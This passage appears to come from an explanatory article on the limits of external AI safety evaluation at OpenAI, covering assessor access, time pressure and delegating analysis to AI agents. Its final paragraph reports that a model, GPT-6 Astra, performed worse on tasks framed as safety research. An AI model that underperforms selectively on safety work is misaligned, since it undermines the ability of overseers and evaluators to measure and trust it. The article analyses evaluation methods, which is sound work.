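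Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

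Wider access would help with questions about how a company trains and monitors its models. It might help less with questions about how a model works internally, because employees may not know either. An evaluator who understands everything the company understands has closed the gap that Anthropic describes, but both could still be unable to predict what the model would do on an untested input. Even on the narrower question of research speed, METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

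Time also limits what an assessor can learn. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and another outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A larger team with several months would have learned more from the same records.

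By comparing scores, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research, without needing to understand the model's neurons. Because scores can depend on framing, someone who had tested the model only on tasks framed differently would have overestimated its performance on safety research. To predict which other framings would lower its scores, researchers would have to test them one by one or find the mechanism that responds to the framing.
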